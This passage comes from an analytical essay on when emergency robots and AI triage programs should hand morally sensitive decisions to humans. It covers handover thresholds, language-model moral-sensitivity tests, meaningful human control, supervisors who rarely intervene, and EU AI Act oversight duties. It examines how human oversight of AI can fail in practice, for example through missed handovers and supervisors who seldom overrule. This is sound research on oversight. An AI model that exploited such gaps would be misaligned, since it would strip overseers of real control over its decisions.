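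Anyone can therefore make a hard decision look routine by leaving out the principles that would change the answer, or make an easy decision look hard by including a principle that is too strict. For example, if a tester included the principle that nobody may ever touch a patient without her explicit consent, even the cardiac arrest in the station would count as sensitive, because the woman cannot speak.

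The tester needs a way to decide which principles are reasonable. Daniels and Sabin's condition is that fair-minded people would accept a reason as relevant. This would exclude the absolute rule about consent and admit both lives and life-years, but applying it takes moral judgement. The test can help someone who already has a reasonable list of principles, with the advantage that others can read the list and object to it.

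A simple yes or no also does not show how evenly the principles compete. Suppose a doctor values survival itself as well as the years that follow, and counts each life saved as worth *x* years in addition to those the patient will live. Anna's total is 0.8 × (*x* + 5) and Ben's is 0.6 × (*x* + 40). Anna's is higher only if *x* is more than 100, which would mean valuing survival itself extremely highly. Most compromises between the two principles therefore favour Ben, though the doctor may still find the decision hard.

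The same check can find the value judgements in ordinary protocols. If a caller has a 10 per cent chance of severe injury, whether the dispatcher should send a trauma team depends on how much worse a missed case is than a needless journey, which is a value judgement. If the chance is 30 per cent, she should send the team whether a missed case is four times as bad or 19 times, so the decision does not depend on that judgement within that range.

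Some published research comes close to this test without using it to recognise moral decisions. Sohmer and colleagues applied different state and hospital protocols to nine invented patients. A 28-year-old firefighter received a ventilator under every protocol that produced a choice, but a 45-year-old nurse received one only under California's, so the decision about the nurse depended on whose principles the hospital had adopted.

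In the kidney interviews, participants tended to decide quickly when every feature they considered relevant favoured the same patient, but struggled when the features favoured different patients. Some then relied on the feature they thought most important, and others gave each patient points. This suggests that hesitation can be a useful sign that a decision is morally sensitive, though an anxious trainee may hesitate over any decision and a hardened doctor may not hesitate at all.

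### Missed decisions and needless handovers

Any of these methods will sometimes class a morally sensitive decision as routine, or a routine decision as sensitive. When a robot makes the first mistake, it makes a moral decision that a human should have made. When it makes the second, a human has to deal with a decision that the robot could have handled.

In the firefighting teams that Verhagen and colleagues described in 2024, a human supervisor can correct the first mistake by taking the decision back from the robot. Their classification of the possible outcomes when the robot keeps a decision comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell signals from noise.

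| | The supervisor takes the decision back | The supervisor leaves it to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| The decision is morally sensitive | Hit | Miss |
| The decision is not morally sensitive | False alarm | Correct rejection |

They consider misses worse than false alarms, because a human still makes the decision after a false alarm. When the system misses a morally sensitive decision, people may die because of a moral choice that no human made, and it may be unclear who should be held responsible.

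A supervisor cannot be relied on to catch the morally sensitive decisions that a robot misses. In the 2025 experiment, the robot with the higher threshold kept some decisions that scored 4.2 or more, and participants took back only about 27 per cent of them. Suppose a robot makes 100 decisions, of which 20 are morally sensitive, and recognises 16 of those 20. If its supervisor catches 27 per cent of the other four, about three will be missed.

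Lowering the threshold would reduce the number of missed decisions, but it would also add needless handovers, and the supervisor needs time to read the robot's explanation and understand the situation each time. Verhagen and colleagues warn in the 2024 paper that an operator with too much or too little to do may miss moral decisions. A robot that hands over nearly everything could therefore overload its supervisor and cause them to miss moral decisions.

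The rescue formula makes the problem of time worse. Its score rises as the collapse gets closer, so the robot is most likely to hand over a decision when a human has the least time to make it. If the building will fall in five minutes, a two-minute handover may determine whether the victim lives. A designer could have the robot warn its supervisor while the score is rising but still below the threshold, so that they already understand the situation when they have to decide.

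Setting the threshold takes the same kind of judgement as setting a trauma cut-off, and the same formula applies. If missing a moral decision is nine times as bad as a needless handover, the robot should hand over whenever the chance that a decision is morally sensitive exceeds 10 per cent. A handover does more harm when the supervisor is already dealing with three other decisions, so the threshold ought to be higher then. The score from 0 to 6 is a predicted rating, not a probability, so nobody can tell from a threshold of 4.2 alone how it balances the two kinds of mistake. The designers would have to test the robot on cases already classified by people, count both kinds of mistake at each threshold, and choose a balance they could defend.

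### Whether language models notice what matters

The fire formulas cover four decisions and a few features. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, can process a description of almost any situation, so it might detect features that nobody listed. Researchers have tested this mainly by giving models short stories and asking which features matter morally.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with members of the public. The first experiment used stories from earlier research in which the moral issues were easy to see. Nearly 600 people read pairs of answers without knowing who had written them, and judged which better identified the morally important features. Four of the models did significantly better than the members of the public, and the other two did about as well as them.

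For the second experiment, the researchers used 12 new stories that buried the important features among irrelevant details. Three of the six models now did significantly worse than members of the public, and the other three did about as well. Professional moral philosophers did no better than the public either. A real emergency is more like the second experiment, because a commander arrives to find important and irrelevant details mixed together.

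The reversal was moderate. The researchers' statistical model implies that judges would have preferred the best model's answer to the human one about 58 per cent of the time in the first experiment, and the worst model's answer about 41 per cent of the time in the second. The human answers were also better than average, because the researchers had picked the best response to each story. All six models are now well out of date.

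*MOREBENCH* (2025) is a larger test that again uses expert lists. Fifty-three people with training or experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for judging how a model reasons about 1,000 dilemmas. More than a third of the criteria concern identifying the relevant considerations. On average, the models' recorded reasoning met about half of these, with individual models ranging from 32 to 69 per cent. The scores may be low partly because some companies release only summaries of their models' reasoning, which can leave out considerations the model took into account.

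A smaller set of 150 dilemmas in the same project is relevant to the change-of-principle test because it required models to reason within one ethical theory at a time. The models did best with Kant's ethics and utilitarianism, meeting about 65 per cent of the criteria for each, and worse with virtue ethics and a theory that bases morality on bargains between self-interested people. If a machine applies some principles less well than others, it could report a change in the answer that came from its own mistake.

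Results from newer models are more encouraging. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), Kilov, Guyot and colleagues tested eight models from 2026 on 1,000 stories. Each model listed the morally relevant features of a story, then listed them again after the researchers added distractions such as an emotional anecdote, irrelevant details or an unrelated conversation. A model that can tell what matters should produce much the same list both times.

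The researchers compared the lists using software that turns text into numbers and measures how close two texts are in meaning, with 1 for the closest match. The models' average scores were between 0.80 and 0.86. Lists from two unrelated stories scored about 0.61 on average, and a much smaller, weaker model fell to about that level or below in several conditions. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what the list was about.

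This is good evidence that irrelevant material does not easily distract the newer models, but weaker evidence that they notice everything important. Suppose a model lists eight features of a story and, after a distraction, repeats seven of them exactly but omits the patient's refusal of treatment, on which the decision depends. If the missing feature matches the others no better than an unrelated one would, it scores 0.61, and the average similarity is still (7 × 1 + 0.61)/8, or about 0.95, which is a very good score.

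Kilov and colleagues acknowledge other limits in the 2026 paper. A model that gave the same vague list for every version of a story would seem perfectly stable. Skill at analysing written cases may also not carry over to practice. The stories were probably easier than real emergencies, because one of the tested models wrote them and the researchers selected the clearest examples of each moral theme.

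The method depends on knowing which details are irrelevant, and that can be a moral question too. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), the source of the emotional anecdotes, describes moral irrelevance as highly subjective and dependent on context. If the victim in the burning building is the commander's brother, some people would call this irrelevant to the rescue, while others would say it gives the commander a reason to let somebody else decide.

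A model may also imitate moral reasoning without having stable commitments. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) attributes this "facsimile problem" to Haas and colleagues. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) goes further, holding that current models lack moral competence if the term requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others.

A robot that only has to pass decisions to a human does not need competence in that strong sense, just as a smoke alarm does not need to care about fires to be useful. But imitation would be a problem if it worked on familiar stories and failed on unfamiliar ones, because a fire service would most want a language model instead of a list for the cases that nobody anticipated.

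None of these tests measures needless handovers. Every story in them contains a moral issue, so a model could flag every decision it saw, even a paramedic's choice of arm for a drip, without lowering its score. A test for emergency work would have to mix cases like the burning building with cases like the cardiac arrest, and count both the routine decisions a model flagged and the sensitive ones it missed.

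## Who should make the decision once it is recognised as sensitive

A robot that recognised every morally sensitive decision would flag the burning building in case C, but someone would still have to decide whether the crew goes in. Some writers hold that only a human may make that decision, because somebody has to answer for the result. Others would let a program decide, provided it decides as a trusted human would, because emergencies leave little time and experts disagree anyway.

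### The case for keeping the decision with a human

If the robot decides by itself to keep the crew outside and the victim dies, her family may ask why. The manufacturer could say the robot worked as designed, the fire service that it bought a certified product, and the supervisor that the robot had decided before he looked at the screen. They may all be telling the truth. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) reviews the literature on such "responsibility gaps", a term that goes back to Andreas Matthias in 2004. In these cases someone has been harmed, but nobody intended or chose the harm in the way that blame normally presupposes.

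Longo follows Santoni de Sio and Mecacci in separating four kinds of responsibility that can be missing. There may be nobody who can fairly be blamed, nobody who can explain the decision to the family, no public body that explains it to citizens, or nobody who was alert and able to prevent the death. If a commander keeps the crew out, the family may suffer the same loss, but they can question him, and he can explain himself, apologise or decide differently at the next fire.

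People who take this position usually call for "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. Such control has two conditions. "Tracking" requires that a system respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans responsible for it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. "Tracing" requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, both technically and morally, what it can do and what effects it may have, so that its actions can be traced to someone who can answer for them.

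The firefighting robot with the higher handover threshold would fail the tracking condition in a cooler building that is one minute from collapse. Any commander would see the imminent collapse as a reason to make the decision himself, but the robot would not hand it over. The robot would also fail the tracing condition if its supervisor knew only that it handed over "sensitive" decisions and its engineers had never considered what its formula implied for a crew in that building.

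Neither condition requires a human to approve every action. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* distinguishes making a moral decision from carrying one out, and the boundary depends on how freely the machine can interpret its orders. A guided torpedo only carries out the moral decision humans made when they fired it. A naval mine that explodes when it detects a certain kind of ship by its sound has a little more freedom, and an unmanned vessel ordered to neutralise anything it classifies as a threat has much more.

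A hospital program that gives the last ventilator to the patient with the lower organ-failure score is carrying out the planners' decision. But if the program is told to choose "the patient who would benefit most", it makes a moral decision itself, even if nobody intended that, because it has to settle whether benefit means a better chance of survival or a longer life afterwards.

People who decide beforehand have time to deliberate but know less about the situation than those on the spot can, who may have only seconds to decide. The chapter on military teams recommends settling as much as possible in advance and leaving late adjustments for the emergency itself. This is also the best reply to the complaint that human control is too slow, since people can exercise most of that control before the emergency.

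The chapter's proposal to reserve for humans every decision that affects human values is too broad, however, because it would include nearly everything a rescue robot does. The proposal is easier to defend if humans keep only the decisions that competent people could not settle by skill or an accepted rule.

### The case for delegating to a program that decides like an expert

Human control also requires a suitable person to be available. A radio link can fail underground or when an enemy jams it, events can happen too fast for anyone to react, and one operator cannot steer a large swarm of drones. A medic with thirty casualties and no working radio has nobody to consult either.

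Researchers in DARPA's In the Moment programme are building alignable decision-makers for such situations. People can set this software to decide as a particular human would where experts disagree. Turek (2024) explains in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program* that the programme measures trust by whether a human is willing to delegate a difficult decision to the software, not by the software's error rate.

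The researchers first give a person a series of triage decisions and score the answers on certain attributes. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, lists four attributes. The examples in the table are invented.

| Attribute | What the person gives priority to | What someone with a high score might do |
|---|---|---|
| Merit focus | Patients who are less to blame for what happened | Treat a pedestrian before the drunk driver who hit him |
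| Affiliation focus | Patients close to the person's own military unit | Treat a comrade before a stranger with similar wounds |
| Personal safety | The person's own safety when triage is dangerous | Wait for the shooting to stop before crossing open ground |
| Search or stay | Looking for more patients over treating the present ones | Leave a stable patient to check the next street |

If competent medics split evenly over which of two casualties to treat first, the fact that half of them disagree with a program's choice does not show that the choice is wrong. A medic could therefore pick a program whose answers resemble his own, much as a patient facing surgery names a relative who knows her wishes to decide for her. Such a program might satisfy the conditions for meaningful human control, because it would respond to his reasons and he could answer for having chosen it. It would not tire,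 and a hospital could examine its answers to thousands of test cases before using it for real patients.

McVay and colleagues tested whether military medical staff would delegate to such programs. They recruited 75 people, most of them combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, and reported results for 64. After answering the attribute questions, participants saw triage decisions by an aligned program set to resemble them, a program set to differ from them, and a baseline program with neither setting. When they had to delegate to either the aligned program or the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85 per cent of the time.

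The medics had to choose between two programs, so their strong preference doesn't show how many would rather have kept the decision themselves. Trust also rose only weakly with alignment, which accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in trust (correlations of 0.22 and 0.23). The attributes do seem to describe more than questionnaire answers, since they predicted whom people treated and evacuated first in a freer virtual-reality exercise. But medics may like a program because it agrees with them, whether or not their patients do better.

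A program set to follow a value may not always act on it. Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025), in *ALIGN*, tested language models on triage questions about six values, including fairness, following protocol and "moral desert" (what a patient deserves). Models not set to a value matched the target about half the time, as expected if a model gives the same answer to a question when the target is reversed. Written instructions raised the average to between 66 and 75 per cent, depending on the model. Two versions of a model that rates how values bear on each choice reached 81 and 83 per cent. At 75 per cent, a medic who delegated 100 such decisions would get about 25 that did not fit the chosen value. Newer models may do better, but a service would need to measure this before relying on them.

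### Whether a human who rarely intervenes controls anything

A service that lets a machine decide can still claim human control if a supervisor is free to overrule it. The 72-person experiment by Verhagen and colleagues shows that this freedom can give the supervisor little control in practice.

Each participant supervised two simulated robots, one after the other, as they searched a burning building of 14 offices for victims. Each run lasted up to 15 minutes. The robot with the low handover threshold passed 70.62 per cent of decisions to the human, and the robot with the high threshold passed 18.58 per cent. Participants could take over any decision a robot had kept, or return one it had handed over.

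Only 38 of the 72 participants (52.78 per cent) noticed the difference between the robots. On average, participants took back only about 27 per cent of the high-threshold robot's more sensitive decisions, but this rate varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points.

A supervisor who lets a robot's decision stand may have considered it and agreed. Participants mostly said they did not intervene because the robots seemed competent, predictable and ethical. Some may also have noticed the difference in how often the robots consulted them without mentioning it, since the researchers asked an open question. Still, a supervisor who cannot tell whether a robot is consulting him on seven decisions in ten or two in ten does not know how much he is deciding, and is poorly placed to answer for decisions he never saw as his.

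Verhagen and colleagues also calculated an overall control score from five measures: how much control participants felt they had, how well they followed the situation, how well they understood the robot, whether they intervened at the right times and how responsible they felt. Each participant's score was the lowest of the five, on the principle that control is only as good as its weakest part. The average was 50.58 per cent with the low-threshold robot and 46.90 per cent with the other. The difference was statistically significant but small, considering that the low-threshold robot handed over nearly four times as large a share of its decisions. Understanding of the robot was most often the lowest measure, in 39 per cent of cases. A fire service might therefore gain more from teaching supervisors how the robot works than from sending them more decisions.

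The information the robot gave people also affected how often they took decisions back. One group saw only basic information about the decision and its score, another also saw how much each feature had added to the score, and a third saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option. This third group took back more decisions than the other two, especially when the high-threshold robot kept decisions that scored above 4.1. One participant in it explained that "an agent should not make highly sensitive decisions". The researchers had written these consequences by hand, knowing how the simulated fires worked. A robot in a real fire would have to predict them, and a wrong prediction could mislead the supervisor.

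The participants were university and personal contacts of the researchers, almost all under 35, and not a sample of firefighters. The simulated firefighters always turned back when conditions were too dangerous, so no decision could lead to their deaths. Experienced commanders with real crews might intervene more often, or less often if they had come to trust the robot after months of good performance.

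Longo cites Sterz and colleagues, who hold that effective oversight requires a supervisor with the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to judge it, self-control and suitable intentions. A supervisor who has ten seconds to read an alert may have the power but not the knowledge. If the rescue then goes badly, she may become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the person nearest the machine who absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system. People who insist on a human in charge can then end up creating a scapegoat, the opposite of what they intend.

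### Three ways to divide triage

The handover robot is only one way to share work between a human and a program. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) compared three designs in a simulated pandemic. They ran the experiment in February 2021, when Dutch hospitals feared running out of beds. Twenty-one people with no medical background played a hospital doctor. In each round, 16 patients arrived in quick succession, and the participant had three intensive care beds, six ward beds and unlimited places for treatment at home. Participants followed a simplified version of the Dutch triage guidelines, and a medical expert judged which decisions complied.

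Everyone first worked alone, then tried the three designs in random order. The table compares each design with working alone.

| Who decided | Decisions that followed the guidelines | Patients who survived | Moral load that participants reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, with a program's advice | More | More | No clear difference |
| The participant for some patients, a program for the others | More, and the most of any design | More | No clear difference |
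| A program for all patients, on the participant's instructions | No clear difference | No clear difference | Less |

Participants who kept some or all of the decisions did better than the program alone. One reason may be that many of them learned to look ahead. A participant might send a severely ill but fit patient to the ward, even though the guidelines called for intensive care, to keep an intensive care bed free for someone worse. Departing from the guidelines for one patient could improve compliance across the whole group. The program could not follow such changes of plan.

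This favours shared work over that particular program, but a better program could also learn to keep a bed free. The solo round always came first, so practice may explain some of the improvement after it. The survival figures come from a health model the researchers invented for the simulation.

Van den Bosch and colleagues write that people had more control when they took advice or shared the patients. But participants' own ratings of control did not differ significantly between the designs, so the claim rests largely on compliance with the guidelines. The researchers call this a weak measure because a team can comply without the human having steered it.

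Moral load fell when the program made the decisions. A hospital might welcome this as relief for exhausted staff, or worry that nobody was weighing the decisions any longer. An hour or two in a simulation cannot show which view is right, and the relief may not last in real work. Longo describes research on remote drone operators in which physical distance did not reliably protect them. Some felt they had failed morally even though they had broken no rule and nobody held them responsible.

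### When a machine only advises

A service might try to avoid all these problems by having the machine advise a human, who makes the decision. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, tested how much such advice influences people who know the adviser well. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked in a command simulation, 41 with a humanoid robot as their assistant and 21 with a person.

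The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians. Their five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers, with about six million deaths in total, to sacrificing all the civilians, with about four million. They chose first without advice, again after the assistant recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, and a last time after it recommended the one with the fewest civilian deaths.

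After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer. The share who changed was almost the same whether the recommendation came from the robot (20 of 41) or the human (10 of 21). After the opposite recommendation, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again, and 16 of the 30 ended with their original answer.

The groups were so small that the margin of error on the difference between robot and human is about 26 percentage points either way, so the study could have missed a fairly large real difference. No group chose again without advice, and some cadets might have changed their minds just because someone asked them twice. All the cadets heard the two recommendations in the same order.

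Advice seems to influence even people who have a low opinion of the adviser. One cadet wrote of the robot, "He is a computer program and does not know moral correctness." Few cadets said they were simply following the assistant. The advice seems to have drawn their attention to one consideration, such as the total number of deaths, which they then weighed more heavily.

A commander in case C could make the final decision and still be steered in this way. He would probably be readier to send the crew if the robot reported only the victim's chance of survival than if it reported only the risk of collapse. Tossell and colleagues recommend that such systems present competing values together. That would reduce the influence of any single recommendation, though the display's designer would still choose which values to show.

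### Loss of moral skill

The case for human control also depends on humans remaining good at moral decisions. Longo takes up the philosopher Shannon Vallor's argument that people gain practical wisdom by repeatedly dealing with particular cases, and may lose the ability to judge those cases if they delegate them. This "moral deskilling" would be especially dangerous in commanders who are still responsible for decisions they no longer practise making.

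In the firefighting experiment, the high-threshold robot left its supervisor about a quarter as many decisions as the other robot did. But those were the most sensitive ones, so he would have lost practice mostly on easier cases. An alignable decision-maker threatens human skill more because it takes over the decisions on which experts disagree. If medics stopped making those decisions, there would eventually be fewer experienced medics for the program to imitate.

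The evidence for moral deskilling is weaker than the argument for it. Longo reports that passive monitoring is associated with poorer awareness of the situation and less readiness to intervene, but this does not show that moral judgement gets worse. Researchers could test for the effect by giving the same hard cases to crews that will get decision-making machines and crews that won't, before the machines arrive and again a year later. In the meantime, a service could have its commanders make some decisions in regular drills with the machine switched off.

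### Whether copying a preference justifies it

Ravichandran and colleagues give an example in which a car injures a thief and, less seriously, a person who tried to stop him. By default, the language model chose to treat the thief first because of his injuries. When the researchers set the same model to give high weight to moral desert, it chose to treat the other person first in the same case, citing his greater "moral merit".

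The program leaves the thief no worse off than a medic with that preference would have, because the medic would have made the same choice. A defender of delegation can point this out, but it shows only that the program is as good as the medic. It gives the thief no reason to accept that either should have used his character to decide when he needed urgent care.

The same problem is clearer when a medic favours his own unit. Under the First Geneva Convention of 1949, only urgent medical reasons can justify treating one wounded soldier before another. A program that accurately copied a medic's preference for comrades with lesser wounds would copy a violation of that rule. DARPA's researchers can measure this preference without approving of it, but a commander who put such a program into service would have to defend that preference.

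Copying a medic's concern for personal safety creates a different problem. Parfit's permission to put one's own life first applies only to someone whose life is at risk, and a robot has no life to protect. If it copies a medic who waits for the shooting to stop, it may let a patient die to protect a machine. The setting makes more sense when the program directs human medics, because their lives are at risk.

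The tracking condition does not settle who should decide, because it could refer to either the reasons that motivate people or the reasons that justify what they do, as Verhagen and colleagues note. A program set to imitate a biased medic responds to the medic's motives, so anyone who wants control to be morally meaningful must also ask whether those motives are good reasons.

A defender could answer that other people share the medic's preference for deserving patients. *Innocence over utilitarianism*, by Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, reports eight experiments with 3,752 people in total. In the basic story, two drunk people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat, and all three fall into cold water. A lifeguard, who is either a human or a robot, has time to save either the two motorboaters or the fisherman.

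In the first experiment, 216 people rated their moral approval of the decision on a seven-point scale. They rated the robot about one point higher for saving the fisherman than for saving the two motorboaters who had caused the crash. For the human lifeguard, the gap was about a third of a point and not statistically significant. When the researchers described different robots to 186 visitors to a Helsinki library, an android capable of independent thought received the lowest approval for saving the motorboaters. A simple floating drone that only followed its program did not receive the extra disapproval that the android did. In a later experiment, where everyone in the water was equally innocent or equally to blame, people instead preferred the robot to save the larger number.

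These results should worry a rescue service that plans to make its robots copy human lifeguards exactly, since the public may condemn a robot for a choice it would accept from a person. But they are a poor guide to what the robot ought to do. In one of the experiments, the motorboater's wealth and social status also affected how people judged the rescue, though much less than his guilt did. Hardly anyone would defend a lifeguard who considered a drowning man's income. A lifeguard also rarely knows who caused a crash, and a robot that guessed wrongly would leave two innocent people to drown.

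Alignable programs have the advantage that others can inspect their settings, whereas a medic may favour his comrades for years without anyone noticing. A service could publish the attributes that its staff may set and forbid the rest. It might let medics choose how readily the program leaves a stable patient to search for others, because staying and searching are both ways of trying to help as many people as possible. It could fix the weight for unit membership at zero. The service would then have made the main moral decision in advance, and each medic would choose only among options that the service could defend to the patients.

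### When no human can answer in time

Waiting for a human answer is itself a decision, because the patients get worse in the meantime. Suppose that a robot in a tunnel can carry out only one of two casualties, and its radio link is slow. Each has an 80 per cent chance of survival if the robot starts at once, and that chance falls by 10 percentage points a minute. If a human takes three minutes to answer, the chance drops to 50 per cent, so asking reduces the expected number of survivors by 0.3.

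If the two casualties have equal claims, the human has no better basis for choosing than the robot has, and the service could have instructed the robot beforehand to choose at random. Waiting for a human makes more sense if the human might correct a mistake, such as carrying out someone who is already dead. Suppose the robot makes this mistake with probability *e* and a human would always prevent it. Acting at once then saves 0.8 × (1 − *e*) lives on average, and waiting saves 0.5. In this invented example, waiting is better only if *e* is greater than 0.375.

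Case C is different because the rescue depends on firefighters. The machine can send them in only if it can contact them, in which case it can also ask the officer leading them. It therefore never needs to order a crew into danger on its own authority. A service could ban such orders absolutely, although a victim might occasionally die while the officer decides.

Van den Bosch and colleagues suggest defining in advance when and how a machine may act if it must make a decision alone. If a robot loses its communication link, its instructions might be to keep searching and mapping, to choose between casualties by a published rule, and to record the information it had at the time. A named officer could approve these instructions and answer for them afterwards.

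No set of instructions will cover every fire, and Van den Bosch and colleagues warn that a program has to improvise when its instructions do not cover the situation. The robot could then prefer actions that a human can still reverse. Cooling a corridor, for example, leaves more choices open than closing a fire door with someone behind it. But this does not help with the two casualties in the tunnel, because leaving either of them cannot be reversed.

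### What European law requires

As Longo notes, the European Union's AI Act classes AI systems for emergency dispatch and the triage of emergency patients as high-risk and requires human oversight of them. The Act's list covers systems that assess emergency calls, send out police, firefighters or ambulances, or set the order in which they go. A robot inside a burning building that decides whether to put out the fire or evacuate people first fits this description less clearly.

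Under Article 14, providers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would exempt a battlefield program like DARPA's but not a version for a civilian ambulance service.

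These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date is for uses that the Act itself lists, including dispatch and triage, and the second is for AI in products that other European safety laws already cover.

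The Act requires that a supervisor be able to intervene, but it does not specify how often a good supervisor would. A service could meet the requirement on paper with a stop button and a training certificate, even if its supervisors almost never intervened. Longo warns that principles such as meaningful human control can turn into checklists and audit trails in this way. Inspectors could test supervisors by planting wrong decisions in a realistic drill, without warning them, and counting how many they catch.
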